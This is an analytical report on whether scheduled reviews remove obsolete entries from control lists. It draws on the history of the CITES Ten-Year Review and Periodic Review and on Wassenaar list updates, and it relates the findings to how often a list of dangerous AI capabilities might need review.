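# Scheduled review of control lists: whether it removes obsolete entries, and how often AI lists would need it

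## What a scheduled review of a control list is

Many treaties, export-control regimes and national laws work through control lists, which are annexes, schedules or appendices that name the things being restricted, such as animal species, toxic chemicals or machine tools. An entry is one item on such a list, together with the wording or number that defines what it covers. Entries can become obsolete as species recover or technologies spread, so some rules require governments to review their lists at set intervals. Whether these reviews actually remove obsolete entries matters to anyone who wants to control artificial intelligence by listing dangerous capabilities, because somebody would have to choose the interval and procedure for keeping that list up to date.

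Two control lists are useful to compare when studying scheduled review. One is based on a treaty and uses majority votes, while the other has no treaty and requires the governments involved to agree unanimously.

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) took effect in 1975 and aims to keep international trade from threatening the survival of wild animals and plants. As of January 2026 it had 185 parties and covered over 40,900 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2026). Appendix I lists species in danger of extinction that trade affects or may affect, and the treaty generally prohibits commercial trade in them. Appendix II lists roughly 97% of the species covered. These are not necessarily in danger now but could become so without regulation,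 and traders may sell them commercially with a permit. Member governments vote on changes to either appendix at the Conference of the Parties, which meets every two to three years. Article XV of the treaty (Centre for International Law, *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, 1973) requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, not counting abstentions, and changes take effect 90 days after the meeting. A government that objects to a change can enter a reservation, after which the other parties treat it as a non-member for trade in that species.

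The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. It began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments kept strategic goods from communist states during the Cold War. Its 42 participating states maintain a Munitions List of 22 categories and a dual-use list of more than 1,000 items, and they update both every year, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods*. The Secretariat calls the decisions "politically binding", but they have no force in international law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile, *Wassenaar Arrangement*, describes a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance. Each state applies the lists through its own legislation. All decisions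 require consensus, so any member can block a change.

### How an entry becomes obsolete

An obsolete entry is one that no longer meets the list's own criteria. An entry is not obsolete merely because exporters find it expensive or a government would rather not have it.

Sometimes an entry becomes obsolete because the danger has gone. The bontebok, an antelope that lives only in South Africa, was down to 17 animals in the 1930s. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that South Africa now puts the population at between 9,800 and 11,000. In late 2025 the Conference of the Parties deleted the bontebok from Appendix II by consensus. But fewer than 2,500 of the animals live within the species' natural range. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Provisional U.S. Positions* (2025) included a finding that the bontebok still met the Appendix II criteria within that range, although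 the United States tentatively supported deletion. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the entry was obsolete, depending on which animals they counted.

An item can also become too widely available to control. The Wassenaar criteria for dual-use goods include whether states outside the Arrangement can supply an item, and whether governments can control its export at all. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) gives the example of satellites, where a government arguing for looser controls would probably point to products with similar functions on sale from non-members. Such a satellite may be as useful to an army as before, but the licence requirement no longer keeps it from anyone. CITES has no real equivalent, since its criteria depend on the survival of the species, and a flourishing trade in a wild animal is more likely to be a reason for control than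 against it.

An entry's wording can also stop fitting what it was written to cover. Wassenaar inherited from CoCom an entry that defined a controlled computer by a calculated performance figure. Evans writes that once people could link computers across the world into a system of any size, exporters and officials could interpret the entry well enough, but what it described had lost its meaning. In wildlife lists, the usual cause is a change in taxonomy. Botanists reclassified four plants of the genus *Chortolirion*, which CITES did not cover, as aloes, which it did. South Africa, Switzerland and Zimbabwe then had to propose amending the aloe entry to account for the change.

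When the danger has gone or control has become futile, the natural repair is to remove the entry from the list or downgrade it to a less strict category, such as from Appendix I to Appendix II. A badly worded entry usually needs rewriting instead, and many entries can be usefully rewritten without making the list any shorter.

### Reviews, expiry clauses and ad hoc proposals

A scheduled review is a reassessment of a list's entries, required by the rules at set intervals. An entry stays on the list afterwards unless someone decides to change it. In the CITES Periodic Review of the Appendices, for example, scientific committees examine selected species and make recommendations, but under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP16)* a species keeps its listing unless the Conference adopts a formal proposal to change it. The same default applied at Wassenaar in 2020, when the pandemic led the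 members to cancel all their meetings and, as NTI records, the 2019 lists stayed in force.

An expiry clause reverses that default by making an entry lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. Neither Wassenaar nor the other export-control regimes apply such a clause to their lists as a whole. Wassenaar occasionally attaches one, called a Validity Note, to a single entry, for example when members must change a text immediately and have no time to think through the effects. Evans counted three active notes in 2012, covering equipment for intercepting mobile communications, information security that does not rely on cryptography, and one type of semiconductor laser.

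Evans uses "sunset clause" for any rule that requires each item to be removed or reassessed after a set period, so the term covers both expiry clauses and reviews. The two are better kept apart, because the same voting rule has opposite effects in each.

Under a consensus rule, a single government can keep an entry on the list through any number of reviews, but if the entry has an expiry clause, a single government can end it by refusing to renew it. Majority voting reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. If 150 CITES parties cast a vote, a deletion needs 100 in favour, so 51 opponents can block it. If the entry instead lapsed unless two-thirds voted to renew it, 51 opponents could remove it.

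Entries can also be removed without a scheduled review. Any CITES party may propose an amendment if its text reaches the Secretariat at least 150 days before a meeting, and a postal procedure allows proposals between meetings. CITES's *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025) lists the 51 proposals that governments submitted for the 2025 conference. Of these, 34 would bring species under control or move them up to Appendix I. Nine would delete a species or some of its populations, or downgrade them. The remaining eight deal with quotas and the detailed terms of existing entries.

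People make ad hoc proposals of this kind only when they have a reason to. In export control, Evans notes, the idea of removing an item often comes from a company subject to the controls. An obsolete entry that costs no one much money may therefore stay on a list for decades. A scheduled review could help mainly by catching such entries.

In practice, the two routes are hard to tell apart from the outside. A recommendation from the CITES Periodic Review reaches the Conference as a proposal like any other, so a deletion is evidence about the review only if the review prompted it. The distinction is even less clear at Wassenaar. Its Experts Group, in which national technical experts negotiate changes to the lists, meets on a fixed annual calendar but mostly works on whatever proposals the members bring, so the choice of entries is closer to ad hoc.

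### Four measures

Systems this different need a common yardstick. Four figures do most of the work:

1. the share of the list that reviewers examine in one cycle;
2. the share of examined entries that they recommend for removal or downgrade;
3. the share of those recommendations that the deciding body adopts;
4. the number of years from the selection of an entry for review to the day a change has legal effect.

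The first three figures multiply together. If reviewers of a hypothetical 1,000-entry list examine 5% of it, recommend changes to 20% of what they examine, and see half of their recommendations adopted, then 50 entries are examined, 10 are recommended for change and 5 change, which is 0.5% of the list per cycle. If 200 of the entries were obsolete at the start, clearing them at that pace would take 40 cycles, even if no others became obsolete in the meantime. When few entries change, a small first figure suggests a shortage of money or staff, while a small third figure points to the politics of the final decision.

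Real reviews rarely publish numbers that fit these definitions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, reviewed both of its lists between 2010 and 2013. One was largely unchanged since the 1970s and the other since the 1990s, and technical experts had pointed out that some of the control parameters were no longer relevant. According to Evans, governments made about 120 proposals and adopted 54. Most of the proposals were to modify entries, and only a few were to delete them. The adoption rate of about 45% combines additions and rewrites with deletions, so it cannot be used as the third measure.

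CITES has a closer precedent for the second. The Species Survival Network's *Summary of Issues to Be Discussed at the Thirty-Third Meeting* (2024), a briefing from a coalition of conservation groups, includes an indicator for the number and proportion of species found to meet the criteria for their appendix. But the indicator combines findings from the Periodic Review with findings from ordinary amendment proposals, and this report needs to separate the two.

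Another weakness of the second measure is that reviewers do not pick entries at random. According to CITES's *Selection of Species for the Periodic Review* (2024), the committees choose a "practical subset" of species. They leave out any that were in a proposal at the previous three conferences or had a periodic review in the last ten years. They start from tables that select species by trade pattern, such as Appendix I species with little or no reported trade between 2013 and 2022. If a fifth of the species chosen this way were in the wrong place, the share among all 40,900 could still be different.

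The same document proposed that the committees select species in July 2024 and review them before the 2028 conference. A change adopted there would take effect 90 days later, roughly four years after selection. Evans estimates that a change at Wassenaar takes at least a year, and often much longer, to go from proposal to national implementation.

### Why few removals prove nothing alone

The obvious way to test a review is to count the entries it removes. At the 2025 conference, governments added 77 species to the CITES appendices. The overview in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025) names one deletion, the bontebok, and two downgrades, the Guadalupe fur seal and a South American conifer called Parlatore's podocarp. An accurate list would produce similar figures if more species were declining than recovering, and the same report describes wild populations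 around the world as in drastic decline, so these figures alone don't show that such lists only ever grow.

A review may remove few entries because the entries are correct. A later revision of the resolution behind the Periodic Review, CITES's *Periodic Review of Species included in Appendices I and II*, gives its purpose as ensuring that species are "appropriately listed". A committee that examined 50 species and rightly confirmed all 50 would have done its job without removing any. Reviews of very different quality can also have the same removal count. Suppose that two reviews each examine 100 entries and remove 2 obsolete ones. If the first list had 2 obsolete entries and the second had 40, the first review removed them all and the second missed 38.

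Some entries also look obsolete but are still needed. Under Article II of the treaty, Appendix II includes species that trade could endanger, and other species that governments must regulate to control trade in the first group. An abundant snake might belong there because customs officers cannot tell its skin from that of a rare one. A reviewer who checked only the snake's population would wrongly recommend removing it.

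In other cases nobody knows whether an entry is obsolete. CITES's *Periodic Review of the Appendices* (2016) reports that reviewers had too little information to judge one species, but found that a plant, *Tillandsia mauryana*, did not meet the Appendix II criteria because there was no international trade in wild specimens. Both might remain on the list after a review, and a count of removals would treat them alike, although only *T. mauryana* would be a known obsolete entry that the system had failed to clear. The third measure is therefore the most informative of the four about whether a review works. If an entry stays on the list after reviewers find that it fails the criteria, its defenders need a different explanation from its having been correct all along.

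## The CITES Ten-Year Review, 1981 to 1994

CITES governments first tried to clean up their appendices as a whole in the 1980s. The Ten-Year Review lasted thirteen years and put 131 proposals before four conferences. Conference papers listed these proposals separately from ordinary ones, so we can tell which deletions the review caused and, for two of the conferences, what share of its recommendations governments adopted.

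### Why the early lists needed cleaning

Negotiators drew up the first appendices in Washington in 1973, before governments had agreed on criteria for listing. Governments adopted the "Berne criteria" at their first conference, in Berne in 1976, but did not yet apply them in full at their second, in 1979. Little or nothing was known about the state of the populations of many species listed in those years, according to CITES's *Eliminación del Apéndice II de las especies que no se han comercializado* (1986), which proposed removing some of them.

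Governments had already dropped a few early entries one by one. A Mexican subspecies of beaver went onto Appendix I in July 1975 and came off in February 1977, according to CITES's record of listing dates. Several Australian mice and marsupials came off in 1979.

In 1981 the conference in New Delhi decided to review the lists systematically. Its Resolution Conf. 3.20 set up regional committees and a Secretariat committee to do this, and a central committee to assess and coordinate their work. Berney (1981) reported in *Third Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* that the same conference also made the lists much longer by extending them to all but three parrot species.

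Two years later, in Gaborone, it was clear that the regional committees would not finish. Governments also concluded that the procedure could not produce the "scientifically sound and effective appendices" they wanted, according to CITES's *Ten-Year-Review Proposals*. A shortage of money and staff was probably part of the reason. The Animals Committee, a scientific body that took over the animal side of the work in 1987, had a far smaller job than the regional committees had set out to do. Even so, it complained in CITES's *Animals Committee* (1989) that it could not run on "individual dedication, volunteer service and donations for travel assistance alone", and asked for $65,000 to cover two years.

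### The "never traded" test

The replacement method came out of a project on heavily traded species. CITES's *Significant Trade in Appendix II Species* (1987) recounts that in 1984 a working group began examining Appendix II species whose trade might be heavy enough to harm them, and that the 1985 conference approved the review procedure the group recommended. Trade records could also show which species nobody had traded. The conference recommended considering those for deletion, unless they were on Appendix II because they looked like another listed species. It also asked the central committee's Swiss chairman to get the Ten-Year Review finished.

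The chairman compiled a list of Appendix II species with no recorded trade since their listing and sent the range States a questionnaire. Its 13 questions included how common the species was, what threatened it, whether anyone had tried to export it illegally, and whether the government would support or oppose deleting it. Twenty-one parties and five non-parties completed the questionnaire, half of the 52 countries that received it. Neither the United States nor Mexico did, although the two countries had 27 of the 61 species and groups that Switzerland eventually proposed.

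To qualify for deletion, a species had to have been listed since 1979 or earlier, have no recorded trade up to the end of 1985, and not be covered as a look-alike by the listing of a larger group, such as a whole genus. Switzerland went ahead with some proposals despite a range State's objection so that the conference could discuss the problem in full. Before the meeting, it dropped one candidate, a blind cave fish from Zaire, after realising that the fish had been listed only in 1981.

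The most important change came in November 1985, when the Standing Committee, which runs CITES business between conferences, decided that a short, simple supporting text would be enough evidence. A full case under the Berne criteria would have been slow and expensive, and often impossible because the species' population at listing was unknown and so couldn't be compared with its current one. The short texts focused on why the species was rare and what would happen if it came off the list.

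The test suits Appendix II better than Appendix I. Commercial trade in Appendix II species is legal, so years without a recorded shipment suggest little demand. For Appendix I species, a lack of recorded shipments could mean that the ban is working.

The review also finds obsolete entries for species that were never endangered by trade, though they can be in serious trouble for other reasons. One of the candidates for deletion was a subspecies of woodpecker that had died out in the Soviet Union and nearly vanished from Afghanistan and western Iran as people destroyed the shrubs it lived in. The Soviet government agreed to its deletion on the grounds that an Appendix II listing could not prevent the loss of its habitat.

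The exemption for look-alikes covered only those listed as part of a larger group, so Switzerland proposed deleting two birds that had entries of their own. Governments had listed the little curlew in 1973 because it resembled another curlew, and the brown-headed gull to prevent trade in the similar relict gull. The Soviet Union did not object to either deletion, noting that people could now tell the two gulls apart in any plumage. The northern pudu, a small South American deer, stayed on the list after the Secretariat pointed out that it resembled a relative on Appendix I.

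Missing records could also mislead reviewers. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, was on the list of untraded species, but the Secretariat then learned that it was apparently traded internationally for scientific purposes and recommended keeping it in the appendices. Another candidate for deletion, the white-eyed river martin, had only one known site in Thailand, where people netting other birds for market inevitably caught some martins. By 1989, two years after both species had been considered for deletion, the Animals Committee expected West Germany to propose the coelacanth for Appendix I, the strictest category, and thought Thailand should do the same for the martin. The Secretariat disagreed about the martin, arguing in CITES's *Recommendations from the Secretariat* that Appendix II seemed sufficient.

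### How the proposals fared

The Secretariat supported the principle of these deletions in 1987, 1989 and 1994, and each time it gave the same four benefits, listed for example in CITES's *Ten Year Review Proposals* (1989). Deletion would:

- do no harm to the species in the wild;
- simplify and rationalise the appendices;
- make the treaty easier to implement and more effective;
- reduce the work of training enforcement officers and identifying specimens.

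Only the first of these concerns the species itself. The others saved officials work, but probably not much for any one entry, since a species that nobody ships needs no permits. Officers did still have to be able to recognise it while it was listed.

| Conference | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 61 | 33 | 28 |
| 1989 | 28 | several as submitted, some after amendment | some withdrawn |
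| 1992 | 27 | several as submitted, some after amendment | some withdrawn |
| 1994 | 15 | 8 | 7 withdrawn |

The 1987 result comes from comparing the proposals with the official list of changes in CITES's *Amendements aux Annexes I et II de la Convention* (1987). Governments removed 37 entries that year, 33 of them through the review. The deletions took effect on 22 October 1987, more than six years after the New Delhi conference ordered the review but only a little over two years after the first range States returned their questionnaires.

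The 54% adoption rate makes the review look somewhat more successful than it was. Twelve of the 33 deletions were freshwater snails from Mexico, and without them the rate falls to 43% (21 of 49). Results also varied widely by country. All 16 proposals for Mexican species succeeded, compared with 3 of the 11 for species from the United States.

Most of the proposals that failed in 1987 were not rejected on their merits. For example, Switzerland withdrew its proposal for the mountain pygmy possum on the understanding that Australia would do more work and resubmit it. It withdrew another, for a group of New Zealand land snails, because the United Kingdom mentioned some minor trade. Both proposals came back in 1997, according to CITES's *Proposals Resulting from the Periodic Reviews by the Animals and Plants Committees*. Australia had never issued an export permit for the possum, yet the Animals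 Committee had advised in 1989 that it should stay on Appendix II. Governments deleted it in September 1997, ten years after the first proposal.

From 1989 the review covered more than untraded Appendix II species. Of that year's 28 proposals, 14 were for deletions from Appendix II, 12 were for deletions of plants from Appendix I and two were for downgrades. Two of the 28 concerned the same tropical tree, *Tachigalia versicolor*, which Switzerland wanted to delete and the United States wanted to downgrade. Both proposals used the same supporting text. The Secretariat attributed the difference to a legal problem in the United States and recommended deletion, because keeping the tree on any appendix served no useful conservation purpose.

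At least three of the 1989 proposals failed, since the three subspecies they covered, all of the red-winged tinamou, a South American bird, were still on Appendix II in 1994. That year's conference approved their deletion without objection, as a late addition to the 15 proposals in the table.

Only three of those 15 were deletions. Ten were downgrades, one would have added species, and one would have marked a mussel as possibly extinct. The purpose had also shifted, as seven of the downgrades were for plants and were essentially meant to reduce growers' paperwork for trade in cultivated specimens. There was considerable trade in *Aloe vera*, all of it in cultivated plants, and the case for deleting it was that it might no longer exist in the wild.

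CITES's *Summary Report of the Committee I Meeting* (1994) records each proposal's outcome in committee. The committee approved six downgrades and two deletions, and the proposers withdrew the other seven proposals. Ethiopia opposed deleting *Aloe vera* because this could make it easier to trade in similar-looking species, but the committee approved the deletion. The Plants Committee and the Secretariat supported deleting a yellow-flowered camellia, but Switzerland withdrew that proposal without a vote after China, the only range State, objected with backing from the United States and Uruguay. The Plants Committee later discussed the plant's status with Chinese officials, and the deletion was back on the agenda in 1997.

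The United States proposed placing all but one subspecies of the urial, a wild sheep, on Appendix II, because it believed that governments had meant to put only that one on Appendix I. Several delegations questioned the taxonomy, and some of the other subspecies seemed to be more threatened than the one that would keep the stricter protection of Appendix I. The committee voted 68 to 3 to send the matter to its scientific bodies, and the United States withdrew the proposal.

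### The 1994 mussel proposal

The strangest use of the review was an attempt to add species. CITES already listed 32 species and subspecies of Unionidae, a family of freshwater mussels. In a Ten-Year Review proposal, the United States sought to extend Appendix II to all the family's North American populations except 14 named species.

Switzerland and Liechtenstein objected to the procedure. As they understood it, the review could move or remove species already on the lists, but new ones needed an ordinary, fully documented proposal. They also found the evidence inadequate. The proposal would add 238 species, for a total of 267, although people harvested only 32 species or subspecies, and most of the existing trade was obviously in mussels that the proposal left out. It gave no population data or ranges for individual species, and 224 of the species had no protection under national law.

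Japan objected that adding species without enough information would burden the officials who administer the treaty and so weaken trade controls for the species that needed them. The Secretariat agreed that the proposal was not a Ten-Year Review proposal and said that it obviously failed the Berne criteria. The United States withdrew all four of its mussel proposals before the committee reached them.

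The Swiss objection matters for more than mussels because the review had deliberately lowered the standard of evidence. A short text is easier to justify for a deletion, since the species has no recorded trade and governments can list it again if trade appears. If the same short text were enough to add species, the review could add poorly documented entries faster than it removed entries, and removing each one would then require a separate case.

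Switzerland had proposed deleting six of the mussels in 1987, and the Secretariat had thought that the family's Appendix I entries should be deleted as well. None of the six was deleted that year. Switzerland withdrew the proposal for three of them on the understanding that the United States would report to the Animals Committee within a year.

The 1994 conference replaced the Berne criteria and repealed the resolutions behind the Ten-Year Review, but the Animals and Plants Committees still had to review the appendices periodically. In 1997 the same three mussels were again proposed for deletion, and there was still no recorded international trade in them. The Secretariat recommended accepting the proposal and regretted that the review of the family had apparently not been completed.

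## The CITES Periodic Review of the Appendices since 2004

The Periodic Review in its present form began in October 2004, when the CITES Standing Committee adopted guidelines for it. Governments set out a full procedure in 2007, in Resolution Conf. 14.8. The CITES Secretariat's *Overview of Species under Review* (2024) lists the species that the Animals and Plants Committees have selected. Most of these species kept their listing or were never reviewed, and nearly every animal species removed from the Appendices was already extinct.

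### The procedure in Resolution Conf. 14.8

The two committees normally choose species after every second conference and have the next two periods between conferences to review them. Conferences take place every two to three years, so a cycle lasts four to six years.

The committees choose from tables of trade and conservation data, which the Secretariat prepares or commissions from consultants. In 2024 it commissioned them from the UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre (UNEP-WCMC). The flowchart that CITES adopted in 2007 sorts species with a single question: in the past ten years, was there legal international trade in specimens other than captive-bred animals and cultivated plants? The next step depends on the answer and on the appendix:

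- Appendix I, with trade: check where the specimens came from and whether governments are managing the listing properly.
- Appendix II, with trade: do nothing, unless the committee thinks that a species listed as a look-alike needs a review.
- Appendix I, with little or no trade: consider a review.
- Appendix II, with little or no trade: recommend a review.

This is a more careful version of the Ten-Year Review's "never traded" test, with a weaker instruction for Appendix I, where the ban itself may explain a lack of trade. The tables also give each species' Red List category (its extinction-risk rating from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, IUCN), range States and date of first listing.

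The Secretariat only has to do all this "subject to availability of funding". If there is no funding, the resolution requires the Secretariat to inform governments and the committee chairs, but it provides no other way to start the cycle.

The committees must then exclude species with a recent proposal or periodic review, species that other CITES reviews already cover, and all great whales. A recent proposal excludes a species even if the conference did not adopt the proposal. After a proposal to delete a species fails, the committees must therefore wait before they can select that species again, although any government can still propose deleting it.

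The Periodic Review should also skip species whose status, range and trade have clearly not changed and whose listing could not need to be amended. This would save reviewers from confirming entries that are obviously correct. But UNEP-WCMC excluded no species on this ground in 2024, because nobody had defined "no change". CITES proposed that the committees study the problem and report to the 2028 conference.

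Once the committees have a list, the Secretariat sends it to all parties and asks the range States whether each species needs a review and whether they want to carry it out. The 2007 text gave them 90 days to reply. The volunteer is usually a range State, but other parties can also do reviews. The United States, for example, reviewed a group of Asian pheasants. If nobody volunteers within two periods between conferences, the committee drops the species from the review list.

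The volunteer writes the review in the format of a proposal to amend the appendices. This takes much more work than writing the short supporting texts that were enough for the Ten-Year Review, which probably helps explain why volunteers are scarce.

If the committee agrees that a species should move to another Appendix or come off the list, it prepares a proposal with the range States and asks one of them to submit it. Under the 2007 text, if none was willing, the Secretariat asked Switzerland, the treaty's depositary, to submit the proposal along with the range States' comments. The conference then votes under the ordinary two-thirds rule.

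### Later revisions

Governments have amended the resolution several times. The 2010 version included a rule for dropping species without a volunteer, which the 2007 text lacked. Governments revised the procedure again in 2016, and the committees used that version to select species in July 2017.

The 2016 conference also settled how to treat extinct species, though in the general listing criteria. An extinct species already on the list should stay there if it meets one of several precautionary criteria. This matters to the review because a large share of its successful deletions involved extinct animals.

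The Animals Committee selected the fin whale for periodic review in 2006. The following year, governments decided that no great whale should have a periodic review while the International Whaling Commission's moratorium was in place, and the fin whale review stopped. The 2022 revision added this restriction in its paragraph on great whales.

Other differences between the 2007 text and the one in force in 2024 are smaller. The wait after a proposal is now three conferences instead of two. The committees no longer have to leave out every species listed in the past ten years under the criteria that replaced the Berne criteria. The resolution also encourages them to work with graduate students and IUCN specialist groups, use existing conservation data, and seek money from importing countries. These suggestions could make reviews cheaper, but they don't oblige anyone to fund or conduct one.

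### What happened to the selected species

The Secretariat's record has one row for each species in each selection. The table below covers all 133 rows for animals selected from 2004 to 2022 and the 106 rows for the first group of plants, selected in May 2005. It excludes later plant selections. The table classifies each row by what had happened to the species' listing by May 2024, even if the change came from a government's own proposal and not from a finished review.

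| Outcome | Animals | Plants (2005 selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the same appendix | 28 | 66 |
| Deleted from the appendices | 11 | 32 |
| Downgraded to Appendix II | 16 | 1 |
| Moved up to Appendix I | 2 | 1 |
| Deletion or downgrade rejected by the conference | 4 | 0 |
| Review complete, no final result in the record | 2 | 0 |
| Dropped for want of a volunteer or money | 43 | 2 |
| Review stopped for other or unstated reasons | 16 | 3 |
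| Still open | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 133 | 106 |

Counting the results required some judgement. The Animals Committee selected one extinct grebe twice, and five of the plant names are synonyms of others in the list. For three Brazilian bromeliads, the recorded recommendation is to keep them in Appendix I, but they were in Appendix II and governments voted to delete them in 2013, so they are counted here as deleted. Madagascar's tomato frog is counted as downgraded, although the Secretariat's own totals appear to treat it as dropped from the review. Nobody had volunteered to review the frog, but Madagascar later proposed the downgrade itself and the conference adopted it.

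Without the duplicates, the table covers 233 species, or about 0.6% of the 40,900 that CITES lists. The later plant selections would raise that figure somewhat. The share of entries is probably higher than the share of species, since one entry can cover a whole genus or family. Even so, the committees selected a very small part of the list in two decades, and many of the species they selected never got a review.

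The record marks 63 animal reviews as complete. In 32 of these, the review or a government concluded that the listing was too strict. The share of obsolete entries across all of CITES may be different, because the selection was not random and governments could volunteer to review species whose listings they wanted to change.

The conference adopted 27 of those 32 changes and rejected four. The record has no vote for the other, a downgrade of the Puerto Rican boa. The conference therefore adopted 87% of the changes that have a recorded vote, compared with 54% of the Ten-Year Review's proposals in 1987.

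All four rejections came in 2013 and concerned Asian birds. Two of the proposals would have deleted the grey junglefowl and the blood pheasant from the Appendices, and two would have downgraded the Caspian and Tibetan snowcocks. New Zealand, which is not a range State for any of these birds, submitted all four.

The 87% rate leaves out recommendations that never reached a vote. In 2012 the Animals Committee recommended deleting four extinct animals and downgrading a small Australian marsupial, but it stopped all five reviews at the same meeting. If these count as failures, the rate falls to 75%. One of the four extinct animals was the Atitlán grebe, a Guatemalan bird, which was the species the committee selected for review twice. After the second selection, in 2017, nobody volunteered to review it, and in 2024 the Secretariat proposed dropping it from the review again. The grebe was still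 on Appendix I then, twelve years after the committee recommended deleting it.

### Which entries came off

Ten of the eleven deleted animals were extinct, including the thylacine, two Australian frogs, New Zealand's laughing owl and a caracara from Mexico. The eleventh was the imperial pheasant from Vietnam. Governments deleted it together with a change to the treaty's rules on standard names, so the deletion was probably a taxonomic correction. In this record, no animal left the appendices because it had recovered.

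Eight of the 11 deleted animals and eight of the 16 downgraded ones were found only on Australian territory, so Australia had no other range State to consult or persuade. One government out of 185 was responsible for 16 of the 27 successful changes. This suggests that the review works best where one government has both the authority and the staff to complete it.

The downgraded Australian animals had not necessarily recovered either. The Red List classified the central rock rat as critically endangered and the western bristlebird, a small songbird, as endangered. Moving them to Appendix II is consistent with the treaty if trade was not the threat. The Soviet government had applied the same reasoning to its vanished woodpecker in the 1980s.

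The plant deletions are harder to credit to the review. Only 12 of the 32 followed a review that the record marks as complete, though the selection of the other 20 for review in 2005 may have prompted some of the proposals to delete them. Of the 32, 24 were cacti from two genera, *Pereskia* and *Pereskiopsis*, which governments deleted in 2007. Mexico had reviewed all seven *Pereskiopsis* species. The Plants Committee supported deleting them if Mexico submitted a proposal, and Mexico did. But only one of the 17 *Pereskia* species had a finished review when Argentina's proposal removed the whole genus.

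The figure of 66 plants kept in place should also be read with caution, because 44 of them were aloes, euphorbias and other succulents from Madagascar. In 2014 the Plants Committee agreed that it had too little information to tell whether these plants were in the right appendix and asked Madagascar for a revised report. Madagascar proposed no change, and speakers at the committee's 2015 meeting supported this. One of the plants, *Alluaudia geayi*, had not been found again, though Madagascar noted that people could confuse it with other species. Some of these listings may well be correct, but the decision to keep them is weaker evidence of that than it would be if the review had had good data from the start.

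Reviews can also make controls stricter. In 2014 the Animals Committee gave priority to three Asian turtles, following decisions by the previous conference. In 2019 governments moved the Vietnamese pond turtle to Appendix I, along with two box turtles that the selection had covered under a single name. The review of the third turtle was still open in 2024.

The Plants Committee reviewed 15 species of *Sclerocactus*, a genus of small cacti from the United States and Mexico. The resulting proposal led governments to move *Sclerocactus sileri* up to Appendix I in 2016, while the other 14 species stayed in their existing appendices. A review that could only remove entries could not have led to this change.

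### Why reviews stall

The largest failure was the review of the cat family. A conference decision in 2004 led to the selection of 39 kinds of cat for review. In April 2008 the Animals Committee ended work on nine of them, including the cheetah, leopard, tiger and snow leopard. The Secretariat later invited governments to complete the outstanding reviews, but none responded, and in March 2012 the committee dropped another 23 from the review.

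Only seven reviews were completed. Four lynx species and the jaguar kept their existing listings. The lion stayed on Appendix II, with a note added on how the listing applies, and governments downgraded the puma in 2016.

Consultation is slow for cats that live in dozens of countries, but this can't fully explain why species were dropped. They included the Iriomote cat, found only in Japan, and the Chinese mountain cat, found only in China, each of which a single government could have reviewed.

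Volunteers remained scarce after the review of the cats. The committee dropped 42% of the animals selected between 2004 and 2010 from the review because no one volunteered to review them. It selected far fewer in 2017, but by 2024 the Secretariat was proposing to drop 28% of those for the same reason. Bhutan had offered to review a langur monkey and a monitor lizard, but the committee dropped both for lack of funds.

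A government that volunteers for a review can also hold it up. The rule on dropping species applies when nobody volunteers, but it sets no deadline for a government that volunteers and never reports back. In May 2024, eight reviews from the 2011 selection were still open, including three that Brazil had taken on and two that Cuba had. The Secretariat said it had contacted the volunteers who had sent no update.

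A periodic review needs a government to volunteer, even when the entry is an acknowledged mistake and seems easy to review. When CITES adopted an updated reference work on bird names, it accidentally placed a form of the channel-billed toucan on Appendix II. In 2023 the Animals Committee proposed a periodic review and asked its regional representatives to find a government willing to do one. The United States offered technical help, but CITES had received no confirmation of a volunteer by the following year.

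The next cycle started about a year late for lack of money. The committees were due to select new species at their meetings in June 2023, but the Secretariat couldn't afford to produce the trade and conservation tables. The United States later paid for them, and the committees received them in July 2024, seven years after the previous selection. The delay left less time for the reviews themselves, because the Secretariat still proposed to end the cycle at the 2028 conference. It also showed that a lack of funding could stop the procedure at its first step.

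### The Caribbean monk seal

The Caribbean monk seal is an especially useful case because nobody disputed that it was extinct. The Red List classed it as extinct, and its former range covered ten countries and territories, including Mexico, the United States, Honduras and Jamaica. It was on Appendix I, so the treaty banned commercial trade in an extinct species.

1. July 2011: the Animals Committee selected the seal for review.
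2. April to May 2014: the committee considered a review by the United States.
3. 2016: the conference settled the rule on extinct species.
4. July 2024: Mexico submitted a new review to the committee.
5. Late 2025: the conference deleted the seal from Appendix I.
6. March 2026: the deletion took effect, 90 days after the conference.

In 2014, the working group supported deleting the seal, but the full committee put off its final recommendation because governments were considering new rules for extinct species. The Secretariat's record therefore includes both a recommendation to delete the seal and a note to defer the decision, and it lists the review as still open.

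Waiting for the rule was defensible, since some extinct species should stay on the list. At the same meeting, a working group agreed in principle to keep the extinct Guam flying fox on Appendix II. Traders could otherwise use its name to ship similar bats without permits. The bat was also listed as part of its whole genus, so removing it would have complicated the list. Its review also had to wait for the new rule.

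But the rule accounts for only two years of the delay. Nearly eight more years passed between the 2016 conference and Mexico's review. The process took more than fourteen and a half years from selection to legal effect.

Other extinct animals were deleted from the Appendices much faster. The committee selected six extinct Australian mammals, including the thylacine and the lesser bilby, at the same July 2011 meeting as the seal. In March 2012 it recommended deleting all six, and Australia submitted the proposals. The deletions took effect on 12 June 2013, less than two years after selection and before the committee had begun to wait for a general rule. The procedure and finding were the same as for the seal, but Australia was the only range State and was ready to act.

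The same contrast appears in other cases:

| Species | Selected | Review or recommendation | Conference vote | Years to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six extinct Australian mammals | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2 |
| Four Australian rodents and two birds | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2 |
| Mexican prairie dog, Aleutian goose and short-tailed albatross | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | 5 |
| Guadalupe fur seal | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 | 8 |
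| *Tillandsia mauryana* | 2005 | 2014 | 2016 | 11 |
| Puma | 2004 | 2015 | 2016 | 12 |
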